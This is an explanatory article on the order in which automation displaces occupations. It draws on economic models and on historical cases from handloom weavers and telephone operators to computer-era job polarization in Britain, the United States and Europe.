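# Which occupations are automated first: low-wage work, the order of displacement and policy preparation

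## What it means for an occupation to be automated first

Automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people did before, has never reached every kind of work at the same time. Power looms, office computers, industrial robots and language models (AI systems that read and write text) each took over some kinds of work well before others, and the workers affected first had the least time to prepare. The low-wage-first case is the long-standing view that automation displaces low-wage and low-skill workers earlier than others. Displacement here means the loss of work because a machine takes over tasks, whether employers dismiss people or do not replace those who leave. Governments can use this view to decide roughly where to direct retraining and income support, but if it is wrong, they may be preparing the wrong people.

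There are at least four candidate orders. A well-known piece of evidence for the first, in which the lowest-paid occupations are automated first, comes from *Technology and Innovation* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2016). It sorted US occupations by hourly pay, using the probabilities of automation estimated in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). The median probability was 0.83 for occupations paying less than $20 an hour, 0.31 for those paying $20 to $40, and 0.04 for those paying more than $40. The same chapter reports the rival view of the economists David Autor and David Dorn that middle-paid workers are displaced first. On their account, computers and robots displace bookkeepers, clerks and some assembly-line workers, but are less able to do the problem-solving in high-paid jobs and the in-person work in low-paid ones. Employment then grows at both ends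 of the pay range and shrinks in the middle, which economists call job polarization.

The argument that the best-paid occupations are automated first rests on exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, reports that exposure to AI rises with wages, depending on how people use AI. Exposure alone does not show whether software will do a task in the worker's place (automation use) or help the worker do it (complementary use). The newest entrants may also be displaced first, at any pay level. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age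 group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The three economists describe the gap but do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies did not all measure the same thing. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines would be able to do, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted people on payrolls.

### Four meanings of "first"

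The first occupation to be automated might be the first for which a machine that can do the work exists, the first in which employers buy and use such a machine, the first in which employment falls, or the first in which pay falls. These events can be decades apart, and some may never happen.

Radiology is the standard example of an occupation that would rank near the front by AI capability or adoption but would be left out of a ranking by jobs lost. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better than they did within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, notes that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator. Hospitals use these tools, but radiologists are in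 greater demand than before, partly because the population is ageing.

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan, and an occupation is a set of tasks done under one job title. A radiologist reads scans, but also checks findings against the patient's history, judges how urgent they are, explains them and signs the report. If software takes over one of these tasks, someone still has to do the others.

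Employment and pay can also move in different directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares employment and average real hourly pay in two clerical occupations that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018.

| Occupation | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
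| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Automation hurt bookkeepers if the measure is employment, and inventory clerks if the measure is pay. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. In bookkeeping, these were mostly the simpler ones, such as basic recording, which left work that needs specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. In inventory work, computers took over the more demanding tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. More people entered the occupation and pay fell. The same pattern held on average across some 300 US occupations, although Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the decline in bookkeepers, which is that the work became so productive that employers needed no more of it.

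Taxi driving followed the same pattern as inventory work. Satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets nearly worthless as a qualification, and the result, as Thompson told MIT Sloan, was "lower wages, but many more drivers". A government that watched only for job losses would have missed the fall in wages. Watching only wages could also mislead, because among the young workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the change has so far appeared mainly in employment and much less in base pay.

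### Pay, schooling and skill

The argument that low-wage work will be automated first usually treats low-wage and low-skill workers as one group. Low-wage workers are those in the bottom part of the hourly pay distribution. Low-skill workers do jobs that need little formal education or training, though those jobs can still be hard. The two groups overlap a good deal, but rankings by pay, education and skill can each put a different occupation at the bottom.

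Pay partly reflects how few people can do a job. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compares crossing guards, whose median US earnings are $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, whose median is $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but most adults could learn the guard's job quickly and few could step into the controller's, so employers pay controllers more. Unions, licences, danger and local shortages also affect pay without changing the tasks. Education describes the person more than the job, so a graduate who waits tables is highly educated but does low-paid, low-skill work.

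Pay rankings also shift over time, sometimes because of automation. In 1980 the inventory clerks in the table earned more than the bookkeepers, but by 2018 they earned much less. Someone who sorted occupations by their 2018 pay would conclude that automation had cut the wages of a low-paid group, when it had helped to make the group low-paid. A fair test of whether low-wage occupations are automated first therefore has to use pay from before automation.

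None of these rankings measures how hard a task is for a machine. Boxing light goods and greeting customers take almost no training, yet Autor and Thompson place such tasks at the frontier of automation because they draw on sophisticated abilities that nearly all people have. Routine tasks, whether manual or mental, are easier to automate because they follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down, but they can take more training. Reconciling a bank statement, for example, is routine but takes more training than stacking a shelf.

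### How a machine changes the demand for workers

Economists study these effects with the task framework. *AI and jobs*, a review from 2025, describes it as opening up the "black box" of production: *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) divides production into tasks, each of which either people or machines perform, and follows what happens when a task passes from one to the other. Three effects matter most, and a simple formula can hold them. Set employment in an occupation at 1 before the machine arrives. Afterwards it is

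L = Q × (1 − d + r)

where d is the share of the work that the machine takes over, r is the amount of new work for people, measured against the old total, and Q is output relative to its former level.

Displacement, d, always lowers employment. The productivity effect works through Q. The machine makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and the tasks people still do require more workers. Reinstatement, r, is the creation of new tasks in which people are employed.

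In a hypothetical occupation, a machine takes over 40% of the work, new tasks add back 10%, and output rises by 20%. Employment is then 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84 of its original level, a fall of 16%. Output would have had to rise by about 43% to keep employment steady. Whether it could rise that much depends on how much more of the product people want when its price falls, which has little to do with what the workers earn.

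The size of the cost saving also matters. *AI and jobs* repeats a warning about "so-so automation", in which the machine is only marginally better than the person it replaces. Such a machine displaces as many workers as an excellent one would, but prices barely fall and the productivity effect is weak. Even a strong productivity effect may not help the displaced workers, because customers who save money on one product often spend it on something else, which creates work in other occupations.

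Reinstatement has historically been large. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. Reinstatement is less dependable as a remedy for any particular group, since new work tends to pay well because it requires new and scarce expertise, which a displaced worker may lack. Its pace also varies. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

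### When automation pays

A machine that can do a job displaces nobody until somebody pays for it. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, set two conditions for automating a task: a system can do it, and the system costs less than the labour. Development is a large part of that cost, and the developer has to pay it however many workers the system replaces. Leaving interest aside, a project pays when

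N × (w − m) × T > D

where N is the number of workers replaced, w their yearly pay, m the yearly cost of running the machine for each worker replaced, T its life in years and D the cost of development.

In a hypothetical example, a developer can build a machine for job A or job B, and either would cost $1 billion to develop. Each machine can do the whole job, and every employer would buy it if it saved money.

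| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| People employed | 3 million | 10,000 |
| Saving per worker if the machine costs $20,000 a year to run | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Total yearly saving | $30 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Saving per worker if it costs $35,000 a year to run | none (a loss of $5,000) | $65,000 |
| Total yearly saving | none | $0.65 billion |

If the machine costs $20,000 to run, replacing a worker in job B saves eight times as much as replacing one in job A. The developer still automates A first because A has 300 times as many workers, so the savings there would cover the development cost in 12 days, compared with 15 months in B. If the machine costs $35,000 to run, it costs more than a worker in A, so the developer automates B first. Nobody automates A, however many people do it, unless wages rise or the machine gets cheaper.

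Now suppose a minimum wage raises pay in A to $36,000 while the machine still costs $35,000. The saving is only $1,000 per worker, but across 3 million workers it comes to $3 billion a year, which puts A first again. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, reach a similar result in a formal model. Machines take over moderately complex tasks and leave the simplest to people when low-skill wages are low and machines are expensive to use on simple tasks. Minimum wages make that outcome less likely. Middle-paid work can therefore be automated first even where machines could do the low-paid work, because the people doing the low-paid work earn so little.

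The example assumes that one developer serves every employer. Often each firm has to pay for its own system, so whether automation is worthwhile depends on how many workers that firm employs. Svanberg and colleagues describe a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system would save some $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. They estimate that, of the wages US firms pay for tasks computer vision could do, only 23% go to tasks that would be worth automating. In a newer model by an overlapping team (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*), the figure is about 11% for firms acting alone, and much higher if one service supplies the whole economy. Low-paid work spread across many small employers has some protection while each firm pays for its own system,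 but could lose it quickly if one service supplied them all.

Li and colleagues also allow for a task to be partly automated. Good accuracy may be cheap while near-perfect accuracy costs many times more, so firms often automate only part of a task and keep people for the rest. The cost of checking the machine's work also matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the time of experts who can verify results as a limit on automation. It draws the boundary between human and machine work task by task, rather than using a single threshold for a whole profession.

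The cost of running a language model may matter less than the invented example suggests. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, found that tasks typical of computer and mathematical occupations dominated its business customers' use, even though they cost those customers over 50% more than sales-related tasks. Across tasks, higher cost went with more use. One would expect this if the model is cheap compared with almost any wage, so that firms choose tasks by how well the model does them and how much the results are worth.

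*On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses résumé data to calibrate a model in which automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder. A plausible reason is that people learn senior work by doing junior work, so having fewer junior workers eventually makes senior workers scarcer and more expensive, which increases the incentive to automate their work.

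All else equal, low pay is a reason for a job to be automated later, because each worker replaced saves the employer less. Low-paid jobs would be automated first only if the work is easier for machines to do, if machines cost less to run than even a low wage, or if so many people do the same low-paid job that small savings add up.

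## Machines from 1760 to 1940: which trades went first and how long recovery took

Cotton was the first British industry to mechanise on a large scale. Machines began to replace its hand spinners in the 1770s and its hand weavers in the 1810s. The two cases support different conclusions about whether low-paid work is automated first.

Spinning, the twisting of raw fibre into yarn, was mostly done by women at home. Early in the eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put the figure at 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule of 1780 and 300 hours by about 1795. Historians disagree about how well hand spinning had paid. Robert Allen places spinners in a British "high wage economy", where expensive labour gave inventors a reason to mechanise. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing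 the Thread*, defend a long series of spinners' wages that contradicts this. Allen had objected that the series relied on part-time and low-quality workers. If Humphries and Schneider are right, a low-paid occupation went first, as one might expect given how many people did the work and how much faster the machines were.

Many displaced spinners soon found other work because cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and weaving was still a hand trade that a family could learn easily and take up at home for little money. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then largely stopped. With this example to draw on, the economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. He withdrew that view in 1821, in a new chapter of his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think what was happening to the weavers probably changed his mind.

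### The handloom weavers

In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as a worker in a cotton factory. By 1820 weavers earned 99 pence, a fifth less than factory workers, and by 1830 only 75. Their real earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820 by any of the main price indices. A parliamentary inquiry of 1835 found that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers who gave evidence were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but wage records also show a steep fall. Weavers also seem to have worked much longer hours for this lower pay, perhaps six days a week in the 1830s compared with four before 1800.

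The number of weavers followed a very different path, as the estimates that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce show.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers (spinning and weaving) |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

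Handloom weavers' pay collapsed while their numbers were still growing, and the jobs disappeared a generation later. Someone who became a weaver at fifteen in 1806 would have been forty before the number of weavers began to fall, and seventy-one when the trade had almost gone.

Power looms are unlikely to have caused all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay before 1820. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton began falling around 1800, when factories did almost no weaving. Even in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, and some 11,000 people worked in factory weaving, against 240,000 handloom weavers. Handloom weaving took in another 56,000 people between 1806 and 1820, which must have pushed rates down, and the slump after the Napoleonic Wars probably lowered them further. Acemoglu and Johnson give the power loom more weight than these figures support, although they also quote the historian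 E. H. Hunt, who dates the decisive pressure from mechanisation to after 1820. The power loom's part in the decline is much harder to doubt by 1833, when Britain had at least 100,000 of them.

Few weavers could move to better work. Lancashire had no other booming industry, spinning was already mechanised, and until the 1820s the cotton factories did not grow fast enough to hire many of them. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Some weavers refused factory work because it meant giving up control over their day. Weavers' low pay probably delayed the switch to power looms.

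Plain cotton weaving took little training, although histories often call these weavers skilled artisans and some of them were. The work paid well around 1800 more because yarn had suddenly become abundant than because skill was scarce. The weavers are therefore good evidence that a well-paid group can lose out early, but weaker evidence that a highly skilled group did.

### What the Luddites objected to

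The Luddites, who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, included skilled workers. In Yorkshire they were croppers, well-paid craftsmen who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. They attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which let less-skilled workers do the same job. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms in 1812, when food prices were very high.

The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, who started the movement, worked on knitting frames themselves, a type of machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cloth that could be cut up into cheap stockings, which soon came apart. They often left alone the frames of employers who kept to the customary rates and methods.

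Many of these workers' demands were for the enforcement of old rules on wages and apprenticeship. Parliament instead rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and repealed the wage-setting and apprenticeship clauses of the Elizabethan labour code in 1813 and 1814.

### Why invention favoured unskilled labour

Economists call a technology skill-biased if it raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones, and unskill-biased if it does the reverse. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) describes much nineteenth-century machinery as unskill-biased, because a machine and a less skilled worker together replaced a craftsman. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change (1998, 2002) offers a reason why inventors developed such machines.

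Suppose an inventor can design a machine for unskilled workers or one for skilled workers. Where unskilled workers are plentiful, a machine for them has more potential users, which makes it more profitable. But plentiful labour also makes the goods it produces cheap, and this reduces what the machine is worth. In Acemoglu's model, with existing technology held fixed, the profit from the unskilled machine relative to the skilled one is proportional to

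(U / S)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where U and S are the numbers of unskilled and skilled workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily production can shift from one group to the other when their relative wages change. If σ is 2, doubling U relative to S raises the relative profit of the unskilled machine by about 41%. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling halves it. The number of potential users therefore matters more whenever σ is above 1. That is plausible for cotton, because buyers of plain cloth had little reason to care whether a craftsman or a child minding a machine had made it.

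Acemoglu applied this to the English cities of the early nineteenth century, where migration from the countryside and Ireland had greatly increased the supply of unskilled labour. The account fits the croppers well, but it is hard to test because population, cities and invention all grew at the same time.

Allen's explanation, that expensive labour encouraged mechanisation, sounds like the opposite, but the two can both be true. A factory owner gains by replacing an artisan when

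a > u + m

where a is the artisan's pay for making a yard of cloth, u the unskilled worker's pay for making the same yard, and m the cost of the machine per yard. High pay for artisans and low pay for unskilled workers both widen the gap. So does a faster machine. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s one boy minding two looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. The power loom could then win even though a week of the weaver's time had become cheaper than a week in a factory.

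Neither theory implies that the direction of invention is inevitable. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this direction also depends on who has power, and point out that before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote.

### Engels' pause

Allen (2009) argued in *Engels' pause* that workers other than the weavers also gained very little for several decades. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English industrial workers in the 1840s. In Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow.

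Allen uses one model to explain why wages first lagged behind output and later rose with it. New technology raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so the return on capital rose from about 10% a year to over 20%. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them in more machinery and buildings. By about the middle of the nineteenth century, there was enough capital to meet the technology's requirements, and wages began to rise in line with output.

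Crafts (2020) disputes much of this in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He calculates that Allen's own method gives 39%, not 46%. The 12% comes from a wage index by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's preferred cost-of-living index would make it 18%. Other historians find much larger wage gains over the same sixty years. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%. If Clark is right, wages rose faster than output and there was no pause, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds his wage series convincing.

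Crafts's main objection concerns labour's share of national income, which Allen has falling from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. The share is

wL / pY = (w / p) / (Y / L)

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y output and p the price of that output. Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought, mainly food and rent, because a good series for p did not yet exist. The prices of what Britain produced, including cotton cloth, rose less or fell faster. With the newer series, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, to about 60% in 1860. Workers' living standards still lagged behind output for much of the period, by a smaller margin, but he does not think that machinery had shifted income from labour to capital. He puts more weight on slow productivity growth and on population, which grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, three times its earlier rate. In earlier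 centuries, he estimates, so much extra population would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

The dispute leaves the path of the national average real wage uncertain, somewhere between long stagnation and moderate growth. Weavers' real wages fell whether adjusted with Clark's price index or Allen's. An economy can do tolerably well on average while workers in one trade get poorer throughout their working lives.

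### Farm workers

Farming is the strongest historical support for the view that low-wage work is automated first. In the 1820s, English farm workers earned about 22 pence a day, while building craftsmen earned 42. In the Swing riots of 1830 they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work.

The largest decline came in the United States, where almost half of workers were in farming in 1870, about a fifth in 1930, and under 2% by 2000. Demand for food could not grow fast enough to keep them all on the land, because people eat only so much, however cheap food becomes. The change was slow, at roughly a third of a percentage point a year, and the number of people working on farms kept rising until about 1910 because the country was growing so fast. Much of the later decline took place between generations, as farmers' children took jobs in towns. Better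 pay drew many of them there whether or not a machine had replaced them, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was displacement. Some departures were certainly forced, as in the 1930s, when many landowners in the cotton South bought tractors and evicted their tenants.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone switchboard operators made up about 2% of working women in the United States, and 4% of young, white, American-born working women. Employers wanted high-school graduates with quick hands and a pleasant voice, and paid them about as much as typists, so this was middle-skill work. Mechanical switching let callers dial numbers themselves. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began installing it in 1919 but did not finish converting its network until 1978.

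Each new telephone subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one, so manual switching became slow and very expensive to run in large cities. Operators' pay had little to do with AT&T's decision to automate. City size explains the timing of conversion far better than any other local characteristic.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, relied on differences in when cities converted. They dated each conversion using AT&T records and some 26,000 newspaper pages, then compared 261 smaller cities that had converted by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. They used online family trees to follow individual operators from one census to the next, since most women changed their names when they married. They also compared operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

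Operators already in the job did badly. Ten years later, those whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been, a reduction of about a third. Among those who had been over 25, the chance of having any job fell by about 7 points. Of those still working, roughly one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation as a result. A few found other work in the telephone industry, but far too few to offset the losses.

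Young women who entered the labour market afterwards fared much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% almost at once, yet the share of young women in work did not measurably change. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more took lower-paid work as waitresses. The average pay level of the occupations they entered fell by about 1%. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as the creation of new work.

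That result needs some caution because operators were such a small share of all young women that the margin of error is nearly as large as the effect one would look for. The recovery also seems to have been weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. Still, the contrast between the two groups is convincing, because a seventeen-year-old in 1930 could train as a typist instead, while a thirty-year-old operator had spent years learning a job that no longer existed.

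### When the institutions changed

Britain eventually built most of the institutions that now support displaced workers, but few came in time to help the weavers. The table counts from 1806, when weavers still earned twice as much as factory workers.

| Institution | Change in Britain | Years after 1806 |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Parliament lifts the ban on them in 1824 | 18 |
| | Unions gain secure legal status in 1871 | 65 |
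| Poor relief | Parliament makes relief harsher in 1834 | 28 |
| Mass schooling | State-funded local schools from 1870 | 64 |
| | Compulsory attendance from 1880 | 74 |
| Unemployment insurance | First national scheme in 1911 | 105 |

Parliament did not pass these laws for the weavers, and the one that came closest to affecting them, the reform of 1834, made matters worse. Before then, many parishes had topped up low wages, which in Allen's view encouraged men to stay in the countryside when industry was growing elsewhere. The reform tried to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help, though many northern towns kept giving relief outside it. Handloom weaving had practically disappeared by the time Parliament provided for schools across the country in 1870. The insurance scheme of 1911 covered trades such as shipbuilding and engineering but not cotton.

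American telephone operators were luckier in their timing, at least in education. High schools spread rapidly between 1910 and 1940, before and during the conversions, and average schooling rose from just over eight years for women born in 1890 to nearly eleven for those born in 1925. This probably helped young women move into office work, although Feigenbaum and Gross did not test it. Older operators had already left school, so they had less to gain. Congress did not provide for unemployment insurance or protect the right to organise until 1935, sixteen years after AT&T's first conversions. Most states paid no unemployment benefits until 1938 or later.

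## Computers from 1970 to 2010: the decline of middle-wage routine work

Many young women who might have become telephone operators in the 1930s became typists and secretaries instead, which was a sound choice for about forty years. Growing businesses produced more and more records, and the office machines of the time still needed people to type, file and add up. Computers could do much of the filing and adding without those workers. As the price of computing fell from the 1970s onwards, machines began to displace people from routine mental work on a large scale, as they had long done in routine manual work.

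### What a programmed computer could do

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) sorted tasks by whether they are manual or mental and by whether they are routine. A task is routine if a programmer can write down the rules for doing it. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are not routine in this sense, because although most adults find both easy, nobody could state the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described this difficulty in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

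| | Routine tasks | Non-routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation, serving bank customers. Computers replace many workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect. |

These predictions concern computers that follow written instructions. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks, the kind of software behind today's language models, only in a footnote, as something still under development.

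Their formal model has one equation for output:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is non-routine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on non-routine work. R and C appear as a sum because a computer can simply replace a routine worker. Employers will therefore pay routine workers no more than a computer costs for the same work. Suppose β is one half. Each 1% fall in the price of computing then lowers pay for routine work by 1% and raises pay for non-routine work by about 1%, because cheap calculation makes an analyst or a manager more productive. Workers who are nearly as good at non-routine tasks switch to them. The economy gets through more routine work than before, with fewer people doing it.

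To test the model, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which government examiners had rated more than 12,000 jobs. They matched the ratings to census and survey records and scored each kind of task so that the average for 1960 was 50. Between 1970 and 1998 the score for routine mental tasks fell by 8.7 points and the score for routine manual tasks by 4.3. The score for analytical tasks rose by 6.8 points, and the score for tasks such as managing and persuading rose by 11.5.

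Industries that computerised faster shifted further away from routine work. This link did not exist in the 1960s, when few firms had computers. Work also changed within occupations. In 1976 the US government's careers handbook described secretaries as people who relieved their employers of routine duties. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Industries with more routine work in 1960 used computers more by 1997, but the amount of routine work accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in computer use among industries.

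### How much of the demand for graduates it explains

Between 1970 and 1998 the number of American graduates grew fast relative to other workers, and their relative pay rose as well. Employers' demand for them must therefore have grown faster than the supply. Economists estimate the shift in demand as

growth in relative employment + σ × growth in relative pay

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between graduates and other workers. Relative employment grew by about 3.3% a year. With σ at 1.4, a common estimate, relative demand grew by about 3.9% a year.

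Autor and colleagues then asked how many more graduates employers would have needed if only the mix of tasks had changed. They concluded that their model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand from 1970 to 1998. The figure depends heavily on what is counted. Counting only movement between occupations, and only the part that computers can account for, the share for the whole period is 20% to 25%. Adding changes within occupations raises it to between 60% and 90%, but that estimate covers only 1980 to 1998. A version of the paper from two years earlier, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001), put the share at 30% to 40%. The three economists also assume that computers caused the change in tasks, although firms choose both together, so they call the calculation illustrative. Computers probably raised demand for graduates substantially, but the 60% figure is too exact to rely on.

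### Britain's "lousy and lovely" jobs

The equation leaves out non-routine manual work because Autor and colleagues expected computers to have little effect on it. *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2004) divided US occupations into three pay groups of equal size. Non-routine manual work was most common in the lowest-paid group and analytical work in the best-paid. In the middle group, 63% of workers had jobs with more routine mental work than average, and 58% had jobs with more routine manual work than average, both higher shares than in the other two groups. Goos and Manning inferred that if computers replaced routine workers, the middle group should shrink while the lowest-paid and best-paid groups grew.

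To test whether middle-wage work had declined in Britain, one study ranked some 370 occupations by their median pay in 1979 and counted the workers in each in 1979 and 1999. Employment grew most in the best-paid fifth of jobs, grew somewhat in the lowest-paid tenth, and shrank in the middle. Counting hours instead of people showed the same pattern. The pattern was clearer for men than for women, for whom it disappeared in some tests.

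| Occupation | Pay in 1979, as a share of the median | Employed, 1979 | Employed, 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistants | 77% | 104,000 | 539,000 | +419% |
| Checkout operators | 65% | 113,000 | 219,000 | +94% |
| Kitchen porters | 66% | 179,000 | 143,000 | −20% |
| Cleaners | 70% | 855,000 | 649,000 | −24% |
| Print compositors | 112% | 49,000 | 12,000 | −75% |
| Grinding machine operators | 117% | 56,000 | 8,000 | −86% |
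| Coal miners at the face | 172% | 76,000 | 5,000 | −93% |
| Software engineers | 164% | 34,000 | 172,000 | +405% |

Computers explain the changes in some of these rows much better than in others. Miners at the coal face, who had earned more than software engineers, lost their jobs when the pits closed, and the closures had more to do with the price of coal and government policy than with computing. Not all low-paid work grew, either. The official group that included labourers, porters and cleaners saw its share of total employment fall by 3.4 percentage points.

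Goos and Manning also estimated how the changing mix of occupations in Britain affected employment at each level of pay between 1976 and 1995. Employment grew only below the 11th percentile and above the 86th. The shrinking "middle" therefore included jobs at the 20th percentile, which were low-paid by most definitions.

### Why carers gained while clerks and machine operators lost

A manual task is much easier to automate if the employer can control the surroundings. On an assembly line, every windscreen arrives in the same place and at the same angle, so a machine can fit it by repeating one movement. A care assistant helps people of different sizes and states of health to wash and dress, in rooms not designed for machines. This work is harder to automate than fitting windscreens, even though it may take less time to learn.

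The formula from the first section, L = Q × (1 − d + r), helps explain the rest. Computers took over almost none of a carer's work, so d was close to zero and employment followed Q, the amount of care that people wanted and could pay for. For clerks, d was large. The industries that employ many clerks grew, which on its own would have raised the clerical share of British employment by 3.3 points. But cutbacks in clerks within industries lowered it by 5.4 points, so it fell by 2.1 points overall.

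Machine operators lost 5.2 points, 3.8 of them because manufacturing declined relative to services. Goos and Manning connect that decline to an argument by the economist William Baumol. Factories can raise output per worker faster than care homes or restaurants, so unless people buy ever more manufactured goods, a growing share of workers will work in services. Imports could also reduce factory employment, so one cannot attribute all of the operators' losses to machines. Jobs that are hard to program can also decline for other reasons, as cleaning did in Britain.

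### The United States and the rest of Europe

The main evidence for the United States comes from David Autor and David Dorn's *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013). Among workers with no college education, the share of hours in service occupations, such as food service, cleaning, security and care, rose from about 13% in 1980 to 20% in 2005. Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets. Places that had specialised in routine work in 1980 adopted computers faster over the next 25 years and moved more of their less educated workers into services. This comparison is more persuasive than the national trend alone, because a change that affected the whole country equally could not explain the differences between places.

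Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, found the same pattern in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. On average, the nine middle-paid occupation groups' share of employment fell by 9.3 percentage points, while the share of the four lowest-paid groups rose by about 3.7 points and that of the eight best-paid by 5.6. In an earlier version (2011), they judged routine work to be the most important factor. They attributed some of the change to offshoring, the movement of work to other countries, and little to differences in how countries set wages.

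*Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe* disputes this reading of the European data. It covers 1995 to 2007 and finds that routine work did not peak in the middle of the skill range. If that is right, computers would have moved employment steadily towards better-paid jobs, and something other than technology would have been the main cause of polarization where it occurred. Low-skill workers would then have been more at risk than Goos and colleagues suppose.

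Findings about routine work depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Autor and colleagues used a rating of finger dexterity to represent routine manual work, but a dentist could score as highly on it as an assembler. Their results changed somewhat when they tried other ratings. The decline in clerical and production work is better established than any explanation of it, because measuring the decline requires only a count of workers in each occupation.

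### Whether polarization explains pay

In Britain, pay at the bottom fell relative to the middle, when it should have risen if employers wanted more carers and checkout operators and fewer clerks. Goos and Manning admitted that this was "something of a problem" for the routine-task account. They found that neither the growing number of women in work nor changes in workers' ages could explain it. They estimated that the changing mix of jobs alone accounts for about a third of the widening gap between middle and low pay, and about half of that between high and middle pay.

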